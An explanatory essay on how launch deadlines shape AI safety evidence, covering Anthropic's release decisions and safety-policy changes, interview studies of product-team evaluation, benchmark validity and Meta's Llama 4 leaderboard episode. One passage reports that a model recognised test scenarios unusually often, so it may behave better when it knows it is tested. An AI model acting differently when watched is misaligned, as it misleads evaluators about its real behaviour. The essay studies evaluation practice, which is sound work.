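# How Release Deadlines Shape the Safety Evidence AI Teams Produce

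## What safety evidence is and how it is made before a release

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before releasing them. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, give a model tasks, record what it does, judge the results and write them up. Senior managers then decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Everyone involved is usually working towards a launch date. Safety evidence is the test results, expert judgements and observations that these people use to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

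Much safety evidence comes from safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something harmful. These two questions call for different methods. Testers may give a model virology problems to learn whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, but examine thousands of its conversations to learn whether it will deceive its users. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of test items with a scoring rule that let testers compare models. A grader, which may be a person, a program or a second model, decides whether each output passes.

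Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, on an automated test of AI research skills, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) as with the standard one. Testers who had tried only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

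In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model or break its safeguards. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic had specialists work through the development of biological and chemical weapons with the model and rate its help on a set scale. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third expert scored it 0. In an uplift trial, which is more controlled, people attempt a task with a model's help and experimenters measure how much difference the help makes. Both methods need skilled people and take far longer than an automated test.

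Results like these mean little without a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold back a release. Developers publish their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in a policy called a safety framework. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023; OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own. These policies began as voluntary, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.

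### The decision to release Claude Opus 4.6

In section 1.2 of the Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, Anthropic describes how it decided which "AI Safety Level", or package of safeguards, the model needed for release. Anthropic already had level 3 in place, which includes filters against requests for help with weapons and protection against theft of the model. The model would have needed more safeguards if it had crossed either of two thresholds. One was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, and the other concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

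Testing began while the model was in training. The teams tested snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Some had gone through safety training, and others were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which show abilities that refusals might hide. The last snapshot was the release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic considered the scores from all of them and, for many of the dangerous-capability tests, reported the best one. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate than to understate what the released model can do.

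Three teams, Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel, then summarised their findings in a capabilities report. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised it. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Throughout this process, Anthropic continued to receive evidence from automated tests, uplift trials, outside red teamers and other third parties, and it consulted external experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, Alignment Stress Testing commented again, and the officer and the chief executive made the decision.

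Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold and released it with level 3 safeguards, though the evidence was not clear-cut. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could have easily ruled out the research threshold, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of its own staff. In an expert uplift trial on weapons, participants did slightly worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor and still made errors that spoiled their protocols, but Anthropic wrote that the case was less clear than it would have liked. The policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, and the available tests were too easy to show the model's limits. It solved nearly all of one benchmark when given thirty attempts at each task.

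Anthropic gives no dates for these steps, so a reader cannot tell how long the reviewing team had with the report, or whether managers had already set a launch date when the team received it. The card does mention time pressure in a passage on staff using the model to repair its own test software. The chief executive, who shared the final say on risk, is also responsible for the company's commercial results.

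### What has changed since

Anthropic replaced the policy behind this procedure in the same month. GovAI recounts that under the earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps a commitment to delay only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

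Anthropic now publishes its fullest analysis in a Risk Report, which covers its models together and appears every three to six months. A system card explains how a new model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the heading "Release decision process". It had not made that model generally available, and it explained that its risk assessments also inform other decisions, such as whether to continue training.

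Anthropic's system cards now describe a shorter decision process. In the Mythos Preview card, and again in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, subject experts document their findings, colleagues give feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The passage mentions neither Alignment Stress Testing nor the chief executive, although the policy still requires the chief executive and the officer to approve each Risk Report. The equivalent passage in the Mythos 5.1 card, from September, names no decision-maker. Anthropic may be describing the same work more briefly, and these documents do not establish that it has dropped the separate critique. The newest card accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's introductory section. He thinks that threshold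 decisions still come down to "vibes", but that most of them are good.

A threshold can change between one model and the next. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that, on a very literal reading, that model and many others could already do this. The later wording applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification of what it had always meant and believes that its past arguments hold under either wording. That may be right, but the new wording removes the literal reading under which existing models had already crossed the threshold.

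### Where a launch date can act

Release pressure is the push from competitors, customers, investors or managers to finish work by a launch date. Anthropic acknowledges some of these sources in its policy. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and adds that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Releases also come close together. The Opus 4.8 card is dated 28 May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, twelve days later. A short interval does not prove that anyone hurried, since different teams may prepare models in parallel.

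A release date can first affect the evidence when a team chooses which tests to run. Anthropic states that it may omit laborious investigations such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is a reasonable way to use limited effort, but a team short of time would also want to omit these tests, and an outsider who sees only the finished card will struggle to tell the two motives apart.

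The team must next choose which snapshot of the model to test. Red teamers and other human participants generally tested an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as representative. According to a summary elsewhere in the same card, however, every evaluation in that section ran on the final snapshot. The technical reason for using a version without safeguards is that refusals lower the scores. Using an early version allows slow tests to start before training ends. Someone must then judge whether the results still hold for the model that customers receive, and any check of that judgement falls in the last weeks before launch.

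The developer decides when and for how long outside testers can examine a model. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) also had ten business days to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, and stressed that it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, from an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model nearly seven weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

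Problems found late are harder to deal with. While evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights "late in our evaluation process" that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. A team in that position can repeat the affected tests and perhaps delay the launch, or it can publish the results with a caveat. Some safety evidence is also needed well before any public announcement. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before staff began to use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, because it was concerned about damage to its internal systems.

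Writing and reviewing can also continue after the launch. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it promised a separate report on sabotage risks shortly afterwards, which it published on 10 February. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected wrong model names on several figures and the setting at which one result had occurred. A more significant case came in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) addressed Anthropic's assessment of the models it had in mid-July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. When the main risk analysis is separate from individual launches, its reviewers don't face a launch deadline, but their objections may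 come after the next release.

### How outsiders can study this work

Two research fields offer ways to study what the published procedure leaves out. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the study of how people work together through computers. Its researchers often visit workplaces and pay particular attention to how people's actual work differs from the official way of doing it. Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make scientific and technical knowledge. Sociologists in this field have asked, for instance, how engineers come to accept that a test fairly represents real use.

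Both fields rely heavily on interviews and ethnography. Interviews are good for learning why a team dropped a test or whom it feared to disappoint, but they depend on memory and candour, and people who volunteer may differ from those who decline. In ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or months watching people at work, which can reveal habits that nobody would think to mention in an interview. However, an ethnographer sees only one or two workplaces, with the permission of whoever runs them. Published studies of machine-learning work also mostly concern ordinary product teams, whose risks and resources differ from those of a frontier laboratory.

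Company documents are the main source on the laboratories themselves. They are reliable on what a company has publicly committed to and which results it chose to report, and embarrassing admissions deserve some extra weight. They are poor evidence about tests that were never run or internal objections that were overruled. Outside reviews help, but the company largely controls their limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

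Journalists can reach employees who will not speak openly, and can sometimes establish when a manager set a date or who objected to it. Readers usually cannot check an anonymous account or judge the motives behind it, and disputes attract more coverage than routine work. Staff also make statements under their own names in posts, open letters and resignation announcements, which are easier to weigh because readers know the author's position. But the people who make them felt strongly enough to speak, often about a part of the company they saw up close, and colleagues who saw the same events differently may have said nothing.

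## Deciding what to test: what field studies of product teams found

Outsiders rarely see how frontier laboratories choose which tests to run, but researchers have interviewed many people who make that choice on ordinary product teams. The most recent studies mainly concern teams that use another company's language model to build a product, such as a chatbot for employees or a tool that summarises conversations between doctors and patients. These teams then have to judge whether the product is good enough to launch.

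A team may test only a few things because its staff lacked time, because they had no suitable test, or because nobody with money or authority asked for one. It matters which explanation is right, since a later launch date directly solves only the shortage of time. Practitioners often give several of these reasons at once.

### How teams evaluate their products

The most detailed recent account is *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners by video between February and May 2025. The participants included engineers, designers, data scientists, researchers and marketing staff. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered how the person evaluated products, what made evaluation difficult and how the organisation affected the work.

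From these interviews, the researchers identified ten practices. Four are ways of evaluating a product. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 tried automated tests. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system informally and judges whether its answers seem right. Three more practices concern how to design an evaluation: defining a vague quality such as "engaging" so that people can assess it, choosing measurements, and turning one-off methods into reusable tools. The last three are organisational, because staff have to agree on what they are measuring, document their methods, and persuade colleagues that evaluation deserves time and money. Ten participants described having to persuade colleagues, while only six described documenting their methods.

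Some vibe checks are more careful than the name suggests. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether the answers sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. This was most of her evaluation. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement used informal prompting to plan an evaluation, first finding out what to look for, then generating many more answers under different settings and having users rate them.

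Participants often chose measurements that colleagues would understand or accept. One team picked the F1 score, a single number that combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A data scientist there explained that people could follow one number even if they did not know what an F1 score was. At another company, designers, managers and engineers discovered in a meeting that they had all been talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents, because it was the option people "were rejecting the least". Agreeing on a measure helps a team run a project, but it is not evidence that the measure captures the most serious way the product could fail.

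Teams at Microsoft, a much richer company, have similar trouble. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied quality assurance there for products built on language models. They interviewed 26 engineers, managers, data scientists and researchers, then emailed a survey to 12,878 staff who had contributed to software containing language-model code. They received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned language-model work. Among those respondents, 46.5% said their teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% said they used well-known metrics without considering whether these fitted their product. One engineer told the interviewers, "We just pick the ones that we are interested in".

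Among respondents, 76.6% reported laborious manual testing as a problem. Van der Maden and colleagues mistakenly cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. The response rate was below 3%, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for Microsoft as a whole. The interviews are more informative, and they suggest that a team with money and shared tools may still not know what to measure.

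### Results that nobody can act on

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 described collecting evaluation data that their teams could not turn into changes to the product. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap. In ordinary software testing, a failed test often shows which part needs fixing. A product built on a language model combines a prompt, a model, its settings and often a system that retrieves documents, and a poor result could come from any of these or from the way they interact. One designer asked what a team could do with a score of 4.6 out of ten if nobody knew what had caused it.

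Comments from users can be just as hard to apply. One team gave its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, although the developers had not. They accepted that she was right but did not know whether to change the tone of the prompt, the chatbot's persona, the length of its answers or the whole flow of the conversation.

In other cases the team had never decided what a bad result would mean. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software asked colleagues what they would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product. She feared that the company would ignore data it did not like. A data scientist at another company said that when an evaluator reports a problem late and without a solution, the response is "Nope! We're pushing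 it live and we'll deal with it later."

A team needs further tests to find the cause of a poor result, and someone with authority to decide what to do about it. A company can hold back a product that gives dangerous answers without knowing why it gives them. A laboratory sets thresholds to decide in advance how it will respond, but they help only if it keeps to them and has a test that can show when a model has crossed one.

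The gap also affects which tests people choose. Staff with little time have good reason to drop a test whose result would change nothing, as Anthropic argues about some uplift trials. But a result can also change nothing because managers have already decided to launch, and then the same reasoning would justify dropping almost any test.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend building evaluation tools before the product's features, keeping a record of what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. This is sensible advice, but it depends on starting early. A team that changes one setting per round needs several rounds to find a fault, and it may not have time for them in the last week before a launch.

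### When there is no suitable test

The clearest evidence that teams lack suitable tests comes from work on agents, systems that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted 20 case studies through interviews and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in use or in a pilot. Three quarters of the case-study teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The researchers say this is mainly because relevant benchmarks are scarce and hard to create. In the survey, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

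Teams had complained of unsuitable tools well before they began building on today's language models. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) drew on 35 interviews and 267 survey responses and found that the methods researchers proposed often did not match the problems product teams faced. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about behavioural evaluation, which means checking how a model handles particular kinds of input instead of looking only at its average score. Eight did no such testing but wanted to, and one of them said that no system was easy to set up. Those who did such testing had written their own scripts or web pages, mainly because existing tools did not work with their data or models.

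These interviews also show that a test can be missing because a team lacked time. Cabrera and colleagues noted that larger companies could spend time building their own tools while smaller ones could not. I would read the interviews with some caution, because the researchers were designing a testing tool and asked about problems that such a tool might solve. People interviewed this way are likely to talk more about tools than about their managers.

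Sometimes the obstacle is disagreement about what the test should measure. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews with people in 23 countries, concludes that teams need to agree with the people concerned on a definition of fairness and on metrics that fit it. More testing time will not produce a useful fairness score for a team that has not settled this. Van der Maden and colleagues also gave uncertainty about methods, rather than a deadline, as the reason some teams "launch without evaluating" at all.

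### Are informal methods good enough?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks and similar methods may be necessary adaptations to the nature of language models. Earlier researchers mostly treated the reliance on manual and informal testing as a weakness that better metrics would eventually fix. A general-purpose model can do well on a public benchmark and badly in a particular product. Its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and users may reasonably disagree about which answer is best. Familiar metrics then produce numbers that don't help the team decide what to do, and new evaluation frameworks can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

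In one example that supports the argument well, a researcher working on voice systems for cars watched people think aloud as they used a prototype. When the model did something only roughly related to a request, the technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. An automated test based on the developers' idea of the right answer would have counted this as a failure.

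The argument is weaker as a general defence of informal testing. Learning a new framework takes time and money, but that has little to do with how language models work. The other three factors do concern the models or how teams use them, but Microsoft staff have found formal tests that can handle some of the variation. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 43.3% of respondents had tried tests that accept a range of answers, for instance by measuring how similar an answer is to one already known to be good. Some teams also used a second language model, because it was more convenient, to judge things that a simpler program could have checked exactly, such as whether generated code had valid syntax.

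It is also unclear how well vibe checks work. Van der Maden and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not compare the faults that teams found informally with those that users later met. Teams may keep using a method for years because it is indispensable or because it is quick and cheap, and interviews with them cannot easily show which. Not all participants were confident in the work, which one described as "not at all scientific".

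Informal testing's greatest weakness for safety is that it tends to miss rare failures and failures that the testers would not notice. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a thousand, a person who tries fifty ordinary conversations has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. The patronising chatbot had seemed acceptable to its developers, and the team would have missed the problem if they had consulted only people like themselves. Informal testing also has no fixed pass mark, so a tester who knows the launch is on Friday can become more lenient without noticing.

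Van der Maden and colleagues want researchers to help practitioners make their informal methods more systematic, so that teams don't rely on impressions alone. This is the most persuasive part of their case. Using a model informally is a good way to discover what needs testing, but it is much weaker as the main evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous. Anthropic had to use it in roughly that way when Opus 4.6 reached the limits of the company's research benchmarks.

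### When nobody asks for the test

A team with the time and method for a test may still not run it because the people who set priorities want something else. The best evidence for this comes from *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), a study of 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. It examined disaggregated evaluations, which measure a system's performance separately for different groups of people, such as speakers of different dialects. The researchers first interviewed a product manager from each team. Seven of the teams, six of which worked on language technology, then took part in two 90-minute workshops to plan such an evaluation for their own product.

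Commercial interests affected the choice of metric most plainly on a team that built a fraud-detection system. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, but the business side did not want to flag almost every client. A technical manager said the customer "defines what is the best metric", and a colleague admitted that the team had given in to the commercial point of view. The customers were companies that ran money-transfer platforms, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion.

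Teams also had to decide which groups to test, because each had listed far more than one evaluation could cover. Some wanted to start with the groups that could suffer the most serious harm, but few had any way of asking those groups about their experience. So participants also considered which groups they already had data on, which problems would be easy to fix, and which failures might go viral or damage the brand. One team discussed testing British English speakers because it could quickly improve the system for them, even though they were unlikely to be among the people the system served worst. Almost every team said its company ranked languages or countries into market tiers, and one manager worried that people in the lowest tier might get a useful feature two years late.

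The teams had little money for this work. They said managers wanted evidence that a product treated some groups worse before paying for the evaluation that would have produced that evidence. One team had no budget for any test that required new data. Another withdrew after the first interview, and its participant said it was hard to get such work prioritised when it did nothing for market share. The seven remaining teams had two to six weeks between workshops. The researchers encouraged them to keep planning in that time, but none had discussed it when they returned. They may have been busy, but this also suggests that nobody at work was expecting the result.

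For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies, all specialists in the social and ethical risks of machine learning, between June and August that year. They found related problems. In some organisations, product teams could choose whether to submit to an ethics review, so adoption was patchy. Responsibility could also be unclear. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a dataset for adversarial testing was representative. In such a case, everyone may agree that a test would be useful but assume that it is someone else's job.

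At Microsoft, by contrast, the company's testing requirements also influence the release schedule. Nahar and colleagues report that every team there must get approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before it releases a feature based on a language model, and again after a significant change such as a switch to a new model. One engineer said that after such a switch, the team repeats its offline tests, does red teaming, gets the board's approval and only then tries the new version on users. A manager said that all this testing and approval affected the release cycle.

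The board checks that teams have followed the company's standard procedures, but the researchers did not assess how many problems it catches, so its existence does not show that the tests are good. In their survey, 55.9% of respondents reported doing safety evaluation and 48% reported red teaming. Some of the others may have left this work to colleagues or not yet reached a release, so the figures do not show that half the teams avoided it.

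Even keen evaluators adjust their plans to what managers will fund. A designer of vehicle voice systems told van der Maden and colleagues that in an early project, user tests mattered only as far as they helped win more investment. Teams that choose tests for that purpose are likely to choose ones the product can pass.

### When there is no time

Madaio and colleagues interviewed a product manager whose team was adding many languages and regions at once, under orders to ship faster. Anything that slowed this down caused tension, the manager said, "because the gas pedal is to the metal". Participants on every team reported pressure to expand into new places, which left them choosing tests for people whose languages they did not speak and whom they had no established way to consult.

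A research manager told Rismani and colleagues about having to build datasets for adversarial testing within a month. The manager's group had to think of all the keywords that might make a model go wrong. The manager knew that people have biases and that such a list includes only what they can think of at the time. The test still took place, but the deadline limited which dangers it could cover, and a reader who saw only the final score would not know this.

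Participants in the same study said that product teams had an incentive to launch and could see risk work as a delay. This is plausible, but many of the people who assess these risks work outside the product teams and do not share their targets, so their accounts of why a team rejected their advice are less reliable than their accounts of the rejection itself.

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists time constraints, caused by industry pressure for rapid releases, among five main obstacles that practitioners described. The others include poor data, missing tools and a lack of expertise. At Microsoft, Nahar and colleagues found that some teams avoided automating their tests to move quickly and later had problems as a result. Without automation, every later round of testing was slower, so a team could run out of time before a launch even if the deadline was reasonable.

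None of these researchers watched a commercial team choose its tests as a launch approached. Rismani and colleagues and Madaio and colleagues heard about deadlines and shipping pressure from people who had experienced them, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* reports similar accounts. Madaio and colleagues also saw teams make choices, but in workshops that the researchers had arranged and timed. Their conclusion that pressure to expand affected nearly every decision is an interpretation of what people said and did there. Van der Maden and colleagues mention tight deadlines as part of the setting, but their interviews give much stronger evidence of confusion about methods and results. Cabrera and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, that small companies lacked time to build tools.

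Researchers can observe teams directly, as they did for *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026). They spent 12 weeks inside a team building a teaching chatbot, though at a university rather than at a company racing its competitors. Madaio and colleagues had called for this kind of observational study in 2021. Interviews are a poor substitute when the question is why a test never happened, because people may find it easier to blame the schedule than to admit that the team did not know how to run the test or that nobody had wanted the answer.

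## Falling back on benchmarks and choosing among scores

A ready-made benchmark lets a team measure something even if nobody has settled what the product needs, because other people have already chosen the questions and written the scoring rule. A program can also often run the whole test in hours. These advantages may help explain why Nahar and colleagues found people at Microsoft using well-known metrics without examining them.

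Speed has been part of the appeal of benchmarks since the 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces modern benchmarks to the Common Task Framework, which speech recognition and machine translation researchers adopted with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Competitors trained their programs on the same public data and submitted them to the same scorer. Researchers who had been getting new experimental results about twice a year could check an idea every hour. Critics had also accused the field of overselling theories that performed poorly, and the framework made this harder to do.

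Readers now expect benchmark scores at a launch. Meta published a set when it announced its model Muse Spark in April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) could therefore report the same day that the model had scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test Meta designed for its own product might have been more informative about that product, but a journalist could not have compared the result with other models' scores.

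Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) compared benchmarking to competitive sport, and some benchmark creators have encouraged the resemblance. Raji and colleagues point out that the creators of GLUE, a set of language tests, advertised its leaderboard as a distinguishing feature, and that the team behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, held an annual competition.

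Competition also influences what people work on. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, discusses Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks favour deep learning because its scores rise reliably with scale. They wrote that if researchers must beat the current record to publish in the best places, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". A product team near a launch has a similar incentive to work on whatever raises its scores on familiar tests and to neglect dangers that no popular benchmark measures.

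### What a score is evidence of

A test has construct validity if it measures the property people use it to measure. If a company reports a high score on a test of "language understanding", a reader who accepts the score as evidence that the model understands language has to believe that the test items represent the tasks, that the scoring rule rewards the right answers, and that doing well on these tasks requires understanding. Raji and colleagues describe validity as a neglected problem in machine learning, partly because researchers know of no simple procedure for checking it.

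GLUE and ImageNet illustrate the problem, since many researchers treated them as measures of general ability. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and kept eight or nine. They rejected some because of licensing problems or awkward formats, and others because models already did too well on them. The resulting collection of English-language tasks was useful, but it wasn't based on an account of what understanding a language involves. ImageNet has a comparable gap in its geographic coverage. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India.

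Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset, however large, can measure general ability. The fact that datasets are finite doesn't justify this conclusion by itself, since a pollster can learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people. But a pollster knows which population the sample should represent and can correct for missing groups. GLUE's tasks could not be sampled this way because there was no list of everything that counts as understanding language. The criticism is therefore most convincing for broad claims, and Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.

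The same percentage can also be good enough on one test and too low on another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. An average over both tests would hide the mushroom score, which is the one that person needs.

Safety benchmarks have these weaknesses too. Kahn reports that on one benchmark, Muse Spark refused 98% of requests that the benchmark's designers judged might help someone develop a biological weapon. This is decent evidence that the model usually refuses requests worded like those in the test, but much weaker evidence that a determined person couldn't get the same help by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The outside evaluator Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised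 test scenarios more often than any model Apollo had previously observed. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

A developer can also raise a score without improving much else. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, with the same amount of training for each. When they increased the share of data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on Chatbot Arena itself. That is a fair correction, but the ArenaHard win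 rate still more than doubled without a matching improvement elsewhere.

Raji and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more than a single score reveals. Researchers can analyse a model's errors, compare its performance for different groups, write test items that systematically cover a problem, or try to make the model fail. All of these take people and time, so a team that turns to a benchmark because it is short of both is unlikely to do much of this afterwards.

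### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a lab presenting a score that came from a different model than the one it released. The score measured how much people liked the model's answers, not safety, but the case is useful here because outsiders had enough data to reconstruct part of what happened.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests. The gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-scoring model will win. On the customary scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests, and a lead of 11 points just under 52%.

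Meta released two models over a weekend, Scout and the larger Maverick, for anyone to download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's press release highlighted Maverick's score of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then found in the small print that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, "optimized for conversationality", which was different from the version it had released to the public. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

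Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, and announced changes to its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version ranked below several older models on LMArena, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

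Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. The accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes in translation. The writer claimed to have resigned from Meta and said that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training. Nobody has publicly verified this account.

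### How many versions Meta had tried

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published evidence that Meta had tested many more versions. In a sample of contests from the site, they identified 27 private variants that Meta had entered before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard in the same period. Developers could see how their private variants scored and did not have to publish the results, so in principle a company could enter many variants and publish only the best result.

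Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by choosing the highest of several scores. They entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they did not establish that Meta picked the highest.

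LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed both the accusation of favouritism and the size of the effect. It said that any developer could test as many variants as it had capacity for, under a policy LMArena had published in March 2024. It also said that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary statistical noise. LMArena is right about the noise, but the point of the experiment is that noise alone can move a model past four competitors, so a company that enters two copies and reports only the higher score will make its model look better than it is.

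The two sides disagree most about how large this advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports the results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena itself estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade as new visitors voted.

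*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out LMArena's objection, distinguishes two reasons why one variant may score above another. It may be better, in which case choosing it is a sensible use of a test, or it may have been lucky in its votes, in which case further votes will correct the error. LMArena is right that a simulation should not combine these two effects and call the total a bias. But further votes will correct the error only if the developer releases the winning variant and visitors keep voting on it. Neither side is neutral, since several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

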